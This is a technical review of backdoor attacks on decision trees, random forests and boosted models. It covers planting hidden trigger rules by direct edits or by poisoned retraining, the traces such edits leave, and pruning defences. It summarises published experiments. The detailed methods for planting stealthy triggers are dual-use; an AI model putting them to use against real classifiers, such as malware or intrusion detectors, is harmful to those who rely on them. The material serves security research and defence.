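The number of edits is lower than the published stopping conditions seem to allow. If a leaf ten tests below the root already has the target label, the algorithm cannot expand any node above it, so all edits must lie in the ten subtrees that branch off the path to that leaf. Each subtree that contains an unlearned path needs at least one edit of its own. A 20-level tree that classifies ten digits should therefore need many more than four edits. The experiments probably used a looser condition that allows expansions above leaves with the target label. Verifiability would still hold, because all triggered inputs that reached an expanded node would go to its new leaf.

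### Regression trees

A regression tree predicts a number instead of a class. Each leaf holds the mean of the training values that reached it. Huang and colleagues propose to extend the direct edit to such trees, but their experiments cover only classification. The rule now forces the output into a narrow interval of width δ:

(f₁ ∈ [l₁, u₁]) ∧ … ∧ (fₖ ∈ [lₖ, uₖ]) ⇒ output ∈ [y, y + δ]

A path is unlearned if a triggered input could follow it to a leaf whose number is outside this interval. The expansion works as before, except that the new leaf holds a number inside the interval.

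Preserving test accuracy can be harder with regression trees. A classifier that mislabels a clean input makes one error, whichever wrong label it gives. Regression accuracy is often measured by the mean squared error, which also depends on how far off each prediction is. If one test input out of 10,000 reaches the new leaf and the prediction is off by 100, that input alone adds 1 to the mean squared error. If the prediction is off by 1,000, it adds 100. A target value far from the usual outputs can therefore noticeably increase the error even if very few clean inputs reach the leaf.

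An ensemble of regression trees averages its trees' outputs, so Huang and colleagues would edit every tree instead of just a majority. Suppose someone edits nine of ten trees to output the same number for triggered inputs. If the tenth tree's output for these inputs varies between 100 and 300, the average still varies by 20, and the rule fails whenever δ is less than 20.

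## Planting the rule through the training data

Someone who controls a tree's training data can get the training algorithm to build in a hidden rule. Huang and colleagues' retraining method adds triggered examples in rounds, using the tree's paths to choose them. In most other experiments, the attacker adds all the examples at once without inspecting the model.

### One example for each unlearned path

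The retraining method has five steps:

1. Train a tree and list its unlearned paths.
2. For each unlearned path, pick at random one training example that follows it.
3. Copy the example, move the copy's features into the rule's ranges, and give the copy the target label.
4. Add the copies to the training data and train a new tree.
5. List the new tree's unlearned paths and repeat from step 2, until none remain or the number of rounds reaches a preset limit.

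The original examples stay in the data with their true labels. Each copy reaches the same leaf as its original, because the method moves a feature only as far as the nearest end of the rule's range. On an unlearned path, that range overlaps the interval that the path allows, so the nearest end is always inside the interval. The copy and its original have different labels, which makes the training algorithm more likely to split the leaf.

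### Where the learned rule ends

In the Iris example, the method copies one setosa from path 1 and one virginica from path 3, sets the copies' sepal width to 2.5 cm and their petal width to 0.7 cm, and labels them versicolor.

The retrained tree that Huang and colleagues show has nine paths instead of eight. Its root tests whether petal width is at most 0.65 cm, while the original root tested petal length. Path 3 also tests whether petal width is at most 1.05 cm. Both thresholds lie halfway between neighboring values in the data. The first is between the widest setosa petal, at 0.6 cm, and the copies, at 0.7 cm. The second is between the copies and the narrowest virginica petal on path 3, at 1.4 cm.

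These tests make the tree label every flower with a petal width between 0.65 and 1.05 cm as versicolor, whatever its other measurements. The intended rule required a single petal width and a sepal width of 2.5 cm. The tree learned no sepal width condition because petal width alone separated the copies from the other flowers.

Someone who edits the tree by hand can choose the margin around the rule's value, but with retraining the margin depends on which clean examples are nearby. Suppose a pixel is black in every clean image that reaches a node and white in every triggered one. A threshold halfway between black and white would let any gray level above 127 out of 255 set off the rule, whereas the directly edited rule in the earlier MNIST example required at least 243.

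Retraining can also change predictions unrelated to the rule. The original tree classifies a flower with petals 1.5 cm long and 1.7 cm wide as setosa, but the retrained tree classifies it as virginica. The two trees agree on all 150 flowers in the dataset, none of which has these measurements.

Huang and colleagues note that retraining a tree teaches it only individual points, while editing it directly can cover a whole range. This is why their retrained forests still failed on some slightly altered inputs in the local-robustness experiment.

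### Why retraining can fail

A direct edit leaves the rest of the tree unchanged, but retraining builds a new tree. Its paths may differ from the ones the method made copies for, and some of the new paths may also be unlearned.

The instability of single trees makes this more likely. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) describes how hospitals that retrain a tree as they collect more patient records may get a notably different one. According to *Boosted decision trees* (2022), an introduction for physicists, the trees can differ drastically in structure, although they perform equally well if the training sample is large enough.

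Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024) point out in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* that one changed label rarely affects the test at the root, which depends on all the training examples. Usually only a small subtree far from the root changes. The Iris root was unusually fragile because petal length and petal width had separated the setosas from the other species equally well. The relabeled setosa copy had a short petal, so it broke the tie in favor of petal width.

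Even if the tree keeps its shape, it may not learn the rule from one copy. Training may separate the copy from its neighbors by a feature the rule doesn't use, such as an unusual sepal length. Other triggered inputs on that path would then keep their old label. A limit on the tree's depth can also prevent the split. If a leaf at the maximum depth holds 30 virginicas and one copy labeled versicolor, it still outputs virginica, and the method would need many more copies to change that.

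### Results on single trees

Huang and colleagues tested retraining on the same six datasets as the direct edit, again with 20 random rules for each. The table shows the averages. The third-to-last column gives the added examples as a share of the original training set.

| Dataset | Examples added | Added per unlearned path | Share of training set (%) | Clean accuracy, before → after (%) | Time (seconds) |
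|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 3.3 | 1.27 | 2.9 | 95.6 → 94.8 | 0.002 |
| Breast cancer | 13.3 | 1.68 | 3.3 | 93.0 → 92.5 | 0.019 |
| Cod-RNA | 529 | 1.29 | 0.9 | 94.2 → 94.2 | 6.9 |
| MNIST | 3,393 | 1.08 | 5.7 | 88.1 → 87.9 | 255.4 |
| Sensorless | 466 | 1.10 | 1.0 | 98.5 → 98.4 | 13.2 |
| Malware | 1,519 | 1.01 | 3.1 | 64.8 → 65.3 | 16.2 |

With a single rule, every triggered test input got the target label on all six datasets. The method needed only one to two added examples per unlearned path. On the malware data it needed almost exactly one, so the first round was enough for nearly all of those paths.

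Clean accuracy changed more than it did after direct edits, and in both directions. On Iris, it fell by 0.8 percentage points, or only about six extra errors across 20 runs of 38 flowers each. On the malware data, it rose by half a point, or about 105 more correct labels out of 21,000.

Retraining became less reliable when Huang and colleagues added several rules at once to forests. They added the copies to each tree's own random sample. In the Sensorless forest, the share of triggered inputs that got the target label fell from 100% with one rule to 92.2% with five and 88.9% with nine. In the malware forest, the share was still 99.8% with nine rules, but clean accuracy changed by 0.58 percentage points. Direct edits reached 100% in all these tests.

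### Early experiments with poisoned data

Between 2019 and 2024, other researchers showed that tree models can learn a trigger without anyone inspecting the models' paths. In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (2019), Bachl, Hartl and colleagues trained random forests of 100 trees to tell network attacks from normal traffic. They used two public datasets, UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS-2017, each with more than two million flows (series of packets between two computers).

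Bachl and colleagues based their trigger on each packet's time-to-live value, which stops the packet from circulating forever if a network routes it in a loop. Packets in a normal flow nearly always share the same value, so the standard deviation is nearly always zero. To mark an attack, they raised the first packet's value by one if it was below 128 and lowered it by one if it was above. In a flow of ten packets with a value of 64, this raises the standard deviation from 0 to about 0.3. The forest learned to treat flows with a nonzero standard deviation as harmless.

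Such flows were rare in the original data, with 7 in UNSW-NB15 and 965 in CIC-IDS-2017. The forests were 99.0% and 99.7% accurate on clean data, and they classified every triggered attack as normal traffic on both datasets. Bachl and colleagues found these accuracies consistent with earlier work but did not compare them with forests trained without the trigger. They later removed most of the trigger's effect by pruning.

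*Exploring Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who cannot choose the labels. Security companies often train classifiers on files that the public submits and that antivirus programs label. The attacker puts the trigger into harmless files, which the antivirus programs correctly label as harmless, and later puts the same trigger into malware.

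They tested this on a boosted model with 100 trees, trained on 600,000 files with 2,351 features each. With 6,000 poisoned files, or 1% of the training data, and a trigger of eight features, the model detected less than 3% of triggered malware on average. It had detected all of these files without the trigger. Accuracy on files without the trigger changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. A trigger of four features still reduced the detection rate by about 60 percentage points.

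Severi and colleagues attribute the effect to density. The poisoned files fill a region of feature space with harmless examples, and the model adjusts its boundary to fit them. This works best where other examples are sparse or the model's predictions are uncertain. Huang and colleagues instead relabel their copies, so they can create a conflict in any leaf they choose.

*Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) mainly studied neural networks but repeated its attacks on XGBoost with four datasets. One trigger set a single feature to a value 10% beyond its normal range. A second trigger set three features to their most common values, a combination that no clean example had. A third attack left the labels unchanged and put a single-feature trigger only into examples of the target class.

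XGBoost gave the target label to all triggered inputs at very low poisoning rates, with two exceptions. The out-of-range trigger worked on 96% of triggered inputs in a particle physics dataset when 1% of the data was poisoned, and the attack with unchanged labels worked on only 83% in a dataset of forest cover types. Clean accuracy stayed almost the same throughout. The trigger made of common values also worked, so no single feature has to look unusual as long as the combination is rare.

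### When boosted trees resist

The attacks do not always work. *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (Kühlem, Otten and colleagues, 2024) compared boosted trees with neural networks on predicting health insurance claims and detecting vehicle insurance fraud.

For health claims, the training data had about 11,000 records. Adding one record for an invented customer, with a low claim amount, halved both models' predictions for that customer. Predictions for other customers with the same pattern of features also fell quickly, and the overall error did not noticeably change.

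On the fraud data, changing the prediction for the added record from "fraud" to "legitimate" usually took more than 200 identical copies of it. When the added records shared only the pattern and varied in everything else, the boosted model did not learn the pattern at all, even with 1,000 of these records in a training set of 12,335.

The models' settings probably explain part of this difference. Each leaf of the fraud model had to hold at least 170 training records, so a few dozen added records could never form a leaf on their own. The minimum for the health model was 27. The health model also gave each new tree's correction more than five times as much weight, so it could fit an unusual record faster.

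In their own tests, Kühlem and colleagues also found that the health attack worked less well on boosted models with fewer leaves. On the fraud data, allowing more leaves made no notable difference by itself, but the model became much easier to attack when they also added trees and lowered the minimum leaf size to 20. The attack's success also depended on the data. The most successful fraud pattern included a misspelled car brand, "Mecedes", which occurred only three times in the training set.

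### What the 2025 and 2026 experiments add

*CatBack* tests one tree model, XGBoost, and three neural networks, so its results do not cover random forests or single trees. The study also includes an attack on Google's AutoML service, but Google does not disclose enough about the service for the attack to count as evidence about trees.

Earlier triggers mostly set features to fixed values. CatBack's trigger instead adds the same amounts to every record, keeping each feature within its range. It can also change categories, such as a person's occupation, by first converting them to numbers. Two triggered records can therefore have quite different values, and a single rule with narrow ranges would not cover both.

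XGBoost learned these triggers from the poisoned data even though the attacker had computed the shifts on a neural network. With 1% of the data poisoned, XGBoost gave the target label to at least 93.5% of triggered inputs on each of five datasets, and to at least 98.5% on four of them. Clean accuracy fell most clearly on a bank marketing dataset, from 85.3% to between 84.5% and 85.0%.

For XGBoost, CatBack's computed shifts had no advantage over a much simpler trigger that sets some features to random values. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the simpler trigger worked on 99.98% of triggered inputs in a census dataset and 99.73% in the bank dataset, compared with 99.51% and 97.27% for CatBack.

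Pleiter and colleagues' trigger of common values worked at least 99.3% of the time on four of the five datasets, but only 18.61% of the time on the census data. Such values probably occur together in many clean census records, since most people, for example, have no capital gains or losses. The true labels of these records would then outweigh the labels of the poisoned ones.

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* directly tests random forests on images. Each forest had 100 trees and was trained on 8,000 images, with another 2,000 for testing. The trigger was a white three-by-three-pixel square in the bottom right corner, and the target label was 0. On MNIST, the trigger worked on every image and lowered the forests' clean accuracy by at most half a percentage point. On Fashion-MNIST, it worked on 99.2% of images at 5% poisoning and on all of them at 10% and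 20%.

The square is easier for a forest to learn because it covers nine pixels. By default, scikit-learn considers 28 randomly chosen pixels out of 784 at each split. A given pixel is among them 3.6% of the time, but at least one of the square's nine pixels is among them about 28% of the time. Over ten successive splits, a tree has a 96% chance of being able to test a pixel in the square.

### Poisoning that lowers accuracy

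Timber, a poisoning attack by Calzavara and colleagues, aims to lower a decision tree's overall accuracy on clean data, which someone planting a hidden rule wants to avoid. The attacker changes the labels of selected training examples but not their features, so there is no trigger. To choose the examples, the attack estimates how much damage each changed label would do, and it saves time by retraining only the part of the tree that the change affects.

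An accuracy check may still fail to distinguish a backdoor from labeling errors. The 2026 evaluation also included an attack that gave randomly chosen MNIST images wrong labels. With 20% of the training data poisoned, the wrong labels lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, by 7.05 percentage points, while the backdoor lowered it by only 0.25. The random forest lost 0.75 points from the wrong labels and 0.5 from the backdoor. Random forests tolerate random labeling errors well, so a small loss of accuracy in a forest could come from careless labeling or from a trigger that works every time.

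## Spreading the rule across an ensemble

Altering just over half of the trees is enough to add a hidden rule to a random forest, and each edit can test just one of the rule's features. A triggered input matches every feature, so all the altered trees vote for the target label. An ordinary input that matches one feature usually changes too few votes to affect the result. Boosted ensembles add scores instead of counting votes, so the number of altered trees does not decide the outcome.

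### Why a bare majority is enough

In a forest of n trees, Huang and colleagues alter n/2 trees, rounded down, plus one. For 200 trees, that makes 101.

Suppose one altered tree gives the target label to every input whose first feature is in the rule's range. A triggered input has all its features in range, so this tree gives it the target label. The same is true of altered trees that test the second or third feature. All 101 altered trees therefore vote for the target label, and the other 99 can't outvote them.

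When there are more than two classes, less than a majority of the trees is often enough. If 80 of 200 trees vote for the target label and the other 120 split evenly among three other labels, the target label wins with 80 votes to 40 for each of the others. But the other trees may not split this way for every triggered input, and a majority is the smallest number that guarantees the target label wins however they vote.

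The majority argument also holds for forests that average class probabilities, as scikit-learn's do, if every new leaf gives the target label a probability of 1. The average is then at least 101/200, or 0.505. If the new leaves gave it only 0.95, the average could be as low as 0.48, and with two classes the rule would then fail. Someone editing the trees directly can set this probability to 1, but after retraining, a leaf may also contain examples of other classes, which lowers the probability.

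The retraining method also changes only a majority of the trees. It adds the copies to each tree's own random sample because that sample omits any given example from the shared dataset about 37% of the time.

### What happens to ordinary inputs

Suppose 101 trees in a forest of 200 are altered, and the rule has three features. Each edit uses one of the three at random, so for a given input, an average of about 34 altered trees test each feature. The number for any one feature will usually be between 24 and 43. A tree with several edits may test different features in different branches.

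A clean input that matches one feature can therefore lose up to about 34 votes to the target label, and one that matches two features can lose up to about 67. The actual number is often smaller because some of these trees may already have voted for the target label, and in others the input may follow a contradictory path, which the edit does not change.

The next calculation goes beyond Huang and colleagues' paper. It assumes two classes and an input that reaches a new leaf in every altered tree that tests a matching feature. In the typical case, the altered trees originally voted in the same proportions as the rest of the forest, while in the worst case they all voted against the target label. The table shows the largest majority against the target label that the edits can overturn.

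| Features matched | Trees forced to the target label | Typical case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 120 to 80 | 133 to 67 |
| 2 | 67 | 150 to 50 | 166 to 34 |
| 3 | 101 | 200 to 0 | 200 to 0 |

For example, if the original vote was 150 to 50, about three quarters of the 67 trees, or 50 trees, had voted against the target label. Switching their votes ties the result at 100 to 100.

The forest's disagreement region is therefore larger than the rule, because it includes inputs that match two features, or even one, if the original vote was close enough. Huang and colleagues consider a clean input to be at risk only if it follows a path open to triggered inputs in every altered tree, which they expect to be rare. This leaves out the inputs in the first two rows of the table, though they acknowledge that they cannot guarantee preservation.

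Suppose each range covers 1% of clean inputs and the features are independent. Out of 10,000 test inputs, about 294 match exactly one feature, three match exactly two, and probably none match all three. If one in twenty of the 294 had a vote of 120 to 80 or closer against the target label, about 15 would change label. If all 101 altered trees tested the same feature, all 100 or so inputs in its range could get the target label. Dividing the features among the trees therefore provides protection that altering many trees would not provide alone.

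Forests also make more mistakes when the vote is close. Some of the changed labels will therefore correct errors, which further reduces the effect on accuracy.

### Results for six forests

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on forests of 100 to 300 trees, again with 20 random rules for each dataset. After either method, the forests gave every triggered test input the target label, whereas the unaltered forests did so for 9.2% to 56.2% of them. The table shows average clean accuracy in percent and time taken in seconds.

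| Dataset | Trees | Original accuracy | After direct edit | After retraining | Time for direct edit | Time for retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 100 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 95.3 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Breast cancer | 200 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 0.56 | 1.5 |
| Cod-RNA | 100 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 49 | 383 |
| MNIST | 200 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 1,831 | 15,261 |
| Sensorless | 200 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 173 | 1,001 |
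| Malware | 300 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 489 | 1,289 |

Direct editing left accuracy the same to three decimal places on all six datasets. Retraining lowered it by 0.1 percentage points on the two smallest. On Iris, that drop is about one extra error across 20 runs of 38 flowers each.

Editing the MNIST forest took about half an hour, or 18 seconds for each of the 101 altered trees, the same as editing a standalone tree. Retraining took more than four hours. Both could be much faster, because the trees in a forest are independent and a program could alter them in parallel.

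Huang and colleagues also generated 500 single trees and 500 forests for each dataset, with different training data and a different rule each time, to compare how much the effect on accuracy varies. The change in clean accuracy varied much less for forests than for single trees, most visibly after retraining on the Iris and breast cancer datasets. After retraining, part of this difference probably comes from the instability of single trees rather than the hidden rules.

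Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Decision Tree Ensembles*, also found that many trees can be wrong on chosen inputs with little loss of test accuracy. To mark a forest as its owner's property, they made certain trees misclassify a secret set of training examples, increasing the weight of these examples until every chosen tree got all of them wrong. This loss was negligible when half the trees were wrong on 2% of the training data, and at most about two percentage points when they varied the share of trees that had to be wrong. However, these trees learned errors on individual examples, while a hidden rule covers a whole range of inputs.

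### Several rules at once

Retraining becomes less reliable with several rules at once, while direct editing does not. The table shows Huang and colleagues' results for up to nine random rules in the Sensorless forest, with times in minutes.

| Rules | Triggered inputs with target label, retraining (%) | Triggered inputs with target label, direct edit (%) | Change in clean accuracy, retraining (points) | Time for retraining | Time for direct edit |
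|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.016 | 17 | 3 |
| 3 | 98.5 | 100 | 0.052 | 52 | 7 |
| 5 | 92.2 | 100 | 0.068 | 104 | 14 |
| 7 | 92.1 | 100 | 0.074 | 214 | 81 |
| 9 | 88.9 | 100 | 0.12 | 350 | 276 |

The average for retraining with nine rules could mean that one rule failed completely or that all nine failed occasionally. Either way, an attacker who retrains a model with many rules can't rely on every rule to work.

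Direct editing changed clean accuracy on the Sensorless data by 0.002 percentage points, an average of 0.2 records in 10,000, however many rules there were. It did not change accuracy on the malware data.

However, the speed advantage nearly disappeared. When the number of rules increased from one to nine, the number of edits per tree rose from 3 to 28, but the time rose almost a hundredfold, probably because each edit creates a second route into the old subtree and so adds paths that must be checked for later rules. With nine rules, the trees can also become up to 18 levels deeper, whereas retraining keeps them within their original depth limit.

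No model can follow two rules that have different target labels if the same input can satisfy both.

### Boosted trees

Huang and colleagues are only partly right that the direct edit should also work for boosted models. The editor can find the paths a triggered input can follow and insert new tests in the same way. But the leaves of a boosted tree hold scores rather than labels, so the editor also has to choose a score for each new leaf and decide which existing scores are already high enough.

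The majority argument also fails, because trees can contribute very different amounts. With two classes, where a positive total means the target label, every triggered input must satisfy

b + A + U > 0

Here b is the model's starting score, A is the total from the altered trees and U is the total from the unaltered ones. To be safe, the editor can add up the lowest score that a triggered input could get from each unaltered tree, and make A large enough to outweigh that sum. This may be more than necessary, since there may be no single input that reaches the lowest-scoring leaf in every unaltered tree.

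One altered tree can be enough. If b is zero and each of 99 unaltered trees contributes at least −0.05, then U is at least −4.95, so a new leaf with a score of 5 guarantees the target label.

Altering a majority of the trees can also be insufficient. Suppose the first ten trees have leaf scores as low as −0.5 and the other 90 have leaf scores between −0.02 and 0.02. If someone alters 51 of the later trees and gives each new leaf a score of 0.02, those 51 trees contribute 1.02 in total, while the first ten can contribute −5.

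Such imbalances occur in practice. In a regression example in *DART* (2015), a paper on a variant of boosting, the first tree contributed a great deal and the later ones almost nothing. Most boosted models reduce this imbalance through shrinkage, which Chen and Guestrin's *XGBoost* (2016) describes as scaling down each new tree's scores to leave room for later trees. With shrinkage, the later trees' contributions in the DART example still fell, but more slowly.

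With more than two classes, the target label's total must exceed every other class's total. scikit-learn grows one tree per class in each round, so a model with ten classes and 100 rounds has 1,000 trees. Only 100 of them affect the target label's total, and raising that total enough works without changing the other 900.

In a regression forest, Huang and colleagues would alter every tree, because the forest averages its trees' outputs. A boosted regression model sums the outputs instead of averaging them, so any variation in an unaltered tree's output carries over in full to the model's prediction.

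If an edit added a large score after testing only one feature, it would change the label of nearly every clean input that reached the new leaf. Dividing the rule among three trees, each testing one feature, reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose triggered inputs have totals as low as −6 before the edits, and each edit adds 2.1. Together the edits add 6.3, which is enough to make those totals positive. But a clean input that matches two of the features gains 4.2, so its label changes if its original total was between −4.2 and 0. At −4.2, the original model gave the target label a probability of only 1.5%. Testing all three features in the same tree would avoid these changes but would add up to six levels to the tree.

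In *Robust Watermarking on Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, Chung, Lao and Zhao (2025) argue that the forest watermark described above is incompatible with boosting because each boosted tree depends on the earlier ones. That watermark trains two groups of trees separately and then mixes them, which would not work for boosted trees. But the dependence arises during training. In a finished model, the other trees' scores are fixed, so a new leaf changes the total only for inputs that reach it. Editing a finished boosted model directly should therefore be possible, though Huang and colleagues did not test this.

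The experimental evidence for boosted models comes from training on altered data. It includes the poisoning results in *CatBack* and two studies that update a finished model without adding trees. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* goes through the trees in order, retrains a subtree if the new data has made its top split a poor choice, and recalculates the leaf scores. After an update with triggered examples, the models gave the target label to every triggered test input on four datasets. Clean accuracy fell by 0.27 points (about five digits out of 1,796) on one set of handwritten digits and rose by 0.37 points on another.

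Chung and colleagues used a similar update to make a boosted model learn new labels for individual examples, but they could not guarantee that it would work. On a letter-recognition dataset, they relabeled examples equal in number to 1% of the training set. The model learned only 51% of the new labels with one way of choosing the examples, and 92% with the best way. Scattered examples are probably harder to learn than triggered ones, which share a pattern that a few splits can separate from the rest of the data.

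## What traces the change leaves, and whether pruning removes it

Besides measuring test accuracy, an inspector can read a small tree node by node or use a program to search a large forest for structures that training would not produce. Anyone with a trusted copy of the model can compare it with the suspect file, which reveals every edit.

No direct edit is stealthy under a literal reading of Huang and colleagues' definition, because the altered file differs from the original. But most inspectors don't have the original and must look for traces in the altered model itself.

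### Traces of a direct edit

A direct edit leaves two tests of the same feature with nearly equal thresholds, such as petal widths of 0.65 and 0.75 cm in the edited Iris tree. The subtrees on either side of the new leaf are identical.

Close thresholds alone are weak evidence that a tree has been altered. The unaltered Iris tree also has a path for an equally narrow range, petal widths between 1.65 and 1.75 cm. Training created that path to fit a real flower, a virginica with petals 4.5 cm long and 1.7 cm wide, but no flower in the dataset has a petal width in the added path's range, 0.65 to 0.75 cm.

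An empty leaf is stronger evidence of a change. Ordinary training does not make a split that leaves one side without examples, so every leaf of an unaltered tree holds at least one training example. This also holds for a random forest, because each tree's random sample comes from the shared training data. An inspector who has this data can run all of it through the trees and look for leaves that no example reaches. The check does not suit CatBoost's default trees, which apply the same test at every node on a level and so often have empty leaves. But editing a single node in such a tree would break that pattern.

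The check raises many false alarms when run on other clean data, because a leaf that holds one image in 60,000 will be empty on a fresh set of 10,000 images about 85% of the time.

Model files from scikit-learn and LightGBM record how many training examples reached each node. XGBoost stores a weighted version, the sum of the loss function's second derivatives over those examples. After an edit, the correct count for the new leaf is zero. If both copies of the old subtree keep their old counts, the total is twice the original. But anyone who can edit the nodes can also edit the counts, so it is safer to recompute them from the training data.

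An edited tree may also exceed the depth limit set for training, since each rule can add two levels. If the supplier states a limit of 20, a tree with 22 levels can't have come straight from training.

These traces repeat across the trees of a forest. Huang and colleagues made an average of 3.2 edits in each altered tree of their MNIST forest, or about 320 edits in 101 trees. If a rule has three features, the forest would contain more than 100 pairs of close thresholds for each feature, all around the same value. A program that lists the narrow ranges in every tree should find these clusters easily, although Huang and colleagues did not test this.

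In the forest watermark by Calzavara and colleagues, half of the trees are altered to misclassify certain examples. This tends to make them larger, although the training procedure limits their growth. Guessing that the deeper trees were the altered ones was right for 57 of 90 trees on handwritten digits, 46 of 70 on breast cancer data and 40 of 80 on a third dataset. These guesses are far too inaccurate to reconstruct the owner's signature, but coin flips would rarely do as well on the first two datasets.

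### Traces of retraining

Retraining leaves fewer traces in the tree, because the training algorithm makes all the splits and the added examples fill the leaves the rule needs. In the retrained Iris tree, the relabeled setosa copy shares a leaf with ordinary versicolors. The virginica copy has its own leaf, for petals longer than 4.95 cm and at most 1.05 cm wide. No flower in the original data has these measurements, so a customer who runs that data through the tree would find this leaf empty.

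The altered training data reveals more because it contains near-copies of existing examples, usually with different labels. But someone who secretly retrains a model is unlikely to hand over the data.

Searching the data for triggers also requires assumptions about what a trigger looks like. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that without information about the structure of the training data, nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a naturally occurring feature. This limit doesn't apply to an empty leaf created by editing the tree directly, because that leaf doesn't come from data.

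### Why reduced-error pruning fails

Pruning simplifies a trained tree, usually to reduce overfitting. Reduced-error pruning replaces a subtree with a single leaf that predicts the most common class in that subtree. It keeps the replacement if accuracy on a clean validation set does not fall.

Huang and colleagues applied this pruning to every tree in forests that contained a hidden rule. They used three fifths of the data for training, one fifth for validation and one fifth for testing. The table shows the results in percent.

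| Dataset | Trees | Clean accuracy, retraining | Triggered inputs with target label, retraining | Clean accuracy, direct edit | Triggered inputs with target label, direct edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 50 | 100 | 95.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Breast cancer | 200 | 97.4 | 99.1 | 98.2 | 100 |
| Cod-RNA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MNIST | 200 | 96.3 | 94.8 | 96.3 | 100 |
| Sensorless | 200 | 99.2 | 88.6 | 99.0 | 100 |
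| Malware | 300 | 71.6 | 100 | 71.5 | 100 |

Pruning did not weaken the directly edited rules. It weakened the retrained rules on four datasets, but the lowest figure was still 88.6%, compared with 9.2% for the unaltered Sensorless forest.

Huang and colleagues say that pruning slightly improved clean accuracy, but the table doesn't show this reliably because the earlier experiments split the data differently. The rise on Cod-RNA, from 96.1% to 100%, is too large for pruning alone to explain.

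Rules edited directly into a tree survive reduced-error pruning because it can't delete a single leaf and keep the branch next to it. Suppose an edit lies above a subtree that correctly classifies hundreds of clean inputs. To remove the new leaf, pruning would have to replace the inserted tests and everything below them, including both copies of that subtree, with a single leaf. This would lower validation accuracy, so the edit stays.

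An edit just above an old leaf is easier to remove. On path 1 of the Iris tree, the leaves on either side of the new versicolor leaf are both setosa. Replacing all three with one setosa leaf does not reduce accuracy, so pruning would delete the rule there and on path 3. The forests in the experiment probably had most of their edits higher up.

Rules inserted by retraining are more vulnerable to pruning because some of their splits only separate the added copies from clean examples. These splits do not help classify clean validation data, so pruning can remove them.

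If only a bare majority of a forest's trees are altered, losing the rule from a few of them can change the forest's prediction. For example, if 101 of 200 trees vote for the target label and the other 99 vote for one other label, removing the rule from two trees reverses the result. The perfect scores after direct edits therefore suggest that pruning left almost all the edits intact, or that enough unaltered trees voted for the target label anyway.

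Huang and colleagues count this result as evidence of stealthiness. But a rule that survives pruning isn't necessarily hard to notice, since the paired thresholds and the empty leaf are still in the file.

### Pruning the leaves that clean data rarely reaches

Bachl and colleagues designed a pruning method to remove backdoors from random forests. They count how many clean validation examples reach each leaf, then delete the least-used leaves first. After a leaf is deleted, the test above it has only one branch left, so that branch replaces the test and receives the deleted leaf's inputs.

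They also tried two refinements. One deletes only leaves labeled as normal traffic, because an attacker wants attacks to look normal. The other deletes shallower leaves first when several are used equally rarely, because they assumed that a simple trigger takes fewer tests to identify than ordinary traffic.

Deleting enough leaves reduced the trigger's success rate on UNSW-NB15 to nearly zero. Accuracy on clean data was still above 99% with 90% of the leaves gone. The method worked even when the validation set was cut to 1% of its original size.

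However, accuracy on this dataset is not very sensitive to missed attacks. Before pruning, the forest was 99.0% accurate and detected 85.0% of attacks, and 85.4% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that only about 3% of the flows were attacks. If pruning made the forest miss another tenth of all attacks, accuracy would fall by only about 0.3 percentage points, so an inspector should also check the detection rate.

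On CIC-IDS-2017, about 30% of triggered attacks still passed as normal after pruning. Bachl and colleagues attribute this to ordinary flows with varying time-to-live values, which were much more common in this dataset than in UNSW-NB15. Such flows in the validation data reach some of the same leaves as the triggered attacks, so pruning keeps those leaves. Deleting only the "normal" leaves helped considerably on UNSW-NB15 but not on CIC-IDS-2017. Taking depth into account removed the backdoor earlier in pruning.

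Reduced-error pruning therefore keeps every leaf in a useful subtree, even one that no clean input reaches. Leaf-usage pruning considers each leaf separately and keeps it only if clean inputs reach it.

Bachl and colleagues planted their trigger through the training data, and no published experiment seems to have tried leaf-usage pruning on trees that were edited directly. It should work well on them, because clean data rarely reaches the new leaf. Once that leaf is gone, triggered inputs continue into the original subtree and get the label they had before the edit. In the Iris tree, deleting the two new leaves would exactly restore the original behavior.

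Pruning would not remove the new leaf if many clean inputs reached it, as in the earlier example of an edit that tests only whether a corner pixel is black. But such an edit would probably also lower the tree's accuracy.

Bachl and colleagues recommend that anyone who supplies a tree or forest include a validation set. This helps if the supplier is honest and an intruder altered the model. A dishonest supplier could put triggered examples into the validation set, so the recipient should prune with data from another source.

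An inspector can also remove whole trees from a boosted model. Chung and colleagues avoid storing their watermark in additional trees because pruning trees that contribute little would easily remove it. The same pruning could delete a hidden rule added as extra trees, but not one in the existing trees.

An owner who knows which training examples carried the trigger may not need to prune. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* describes an update that removes the influence of chosen examples from a trained model. After the update, the trigger worked no more often than in a model trained only on clean data.

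### Plotting the effect of one feature

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. To calculate it at a value w, one sets feature i to w in every example, leaves the other features unchanged, and averages the model's outputs f:

PDPᵢ(w) = average of f(x with feature i set to w) over all examples x

Repeating this for many values of w gives a curve. A hidden rule can appear as a sudden dip or peak at the trigger value.

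For example, suppose both edits to the Iris tree test petal width. If all 150 flowers are given the same petal width, the original tree labels 54 of them (36%) as versicolor at any width up to 1.55 cm. In the edited tree, this share jumps to 100% around 0.7 cm and then returns to 36%.

The plot uses some combinations that no real flower has, such as a petal 6 cm long and 0.7 cm wide. Accumulated local effects plots avoid most of these by using only examples whose own value is close to w. Bachl and colleagues used the ten closest. But unlikely combinations can be useful when searching for a hidden rule, because an input that triggers the rule may also be unlikely.

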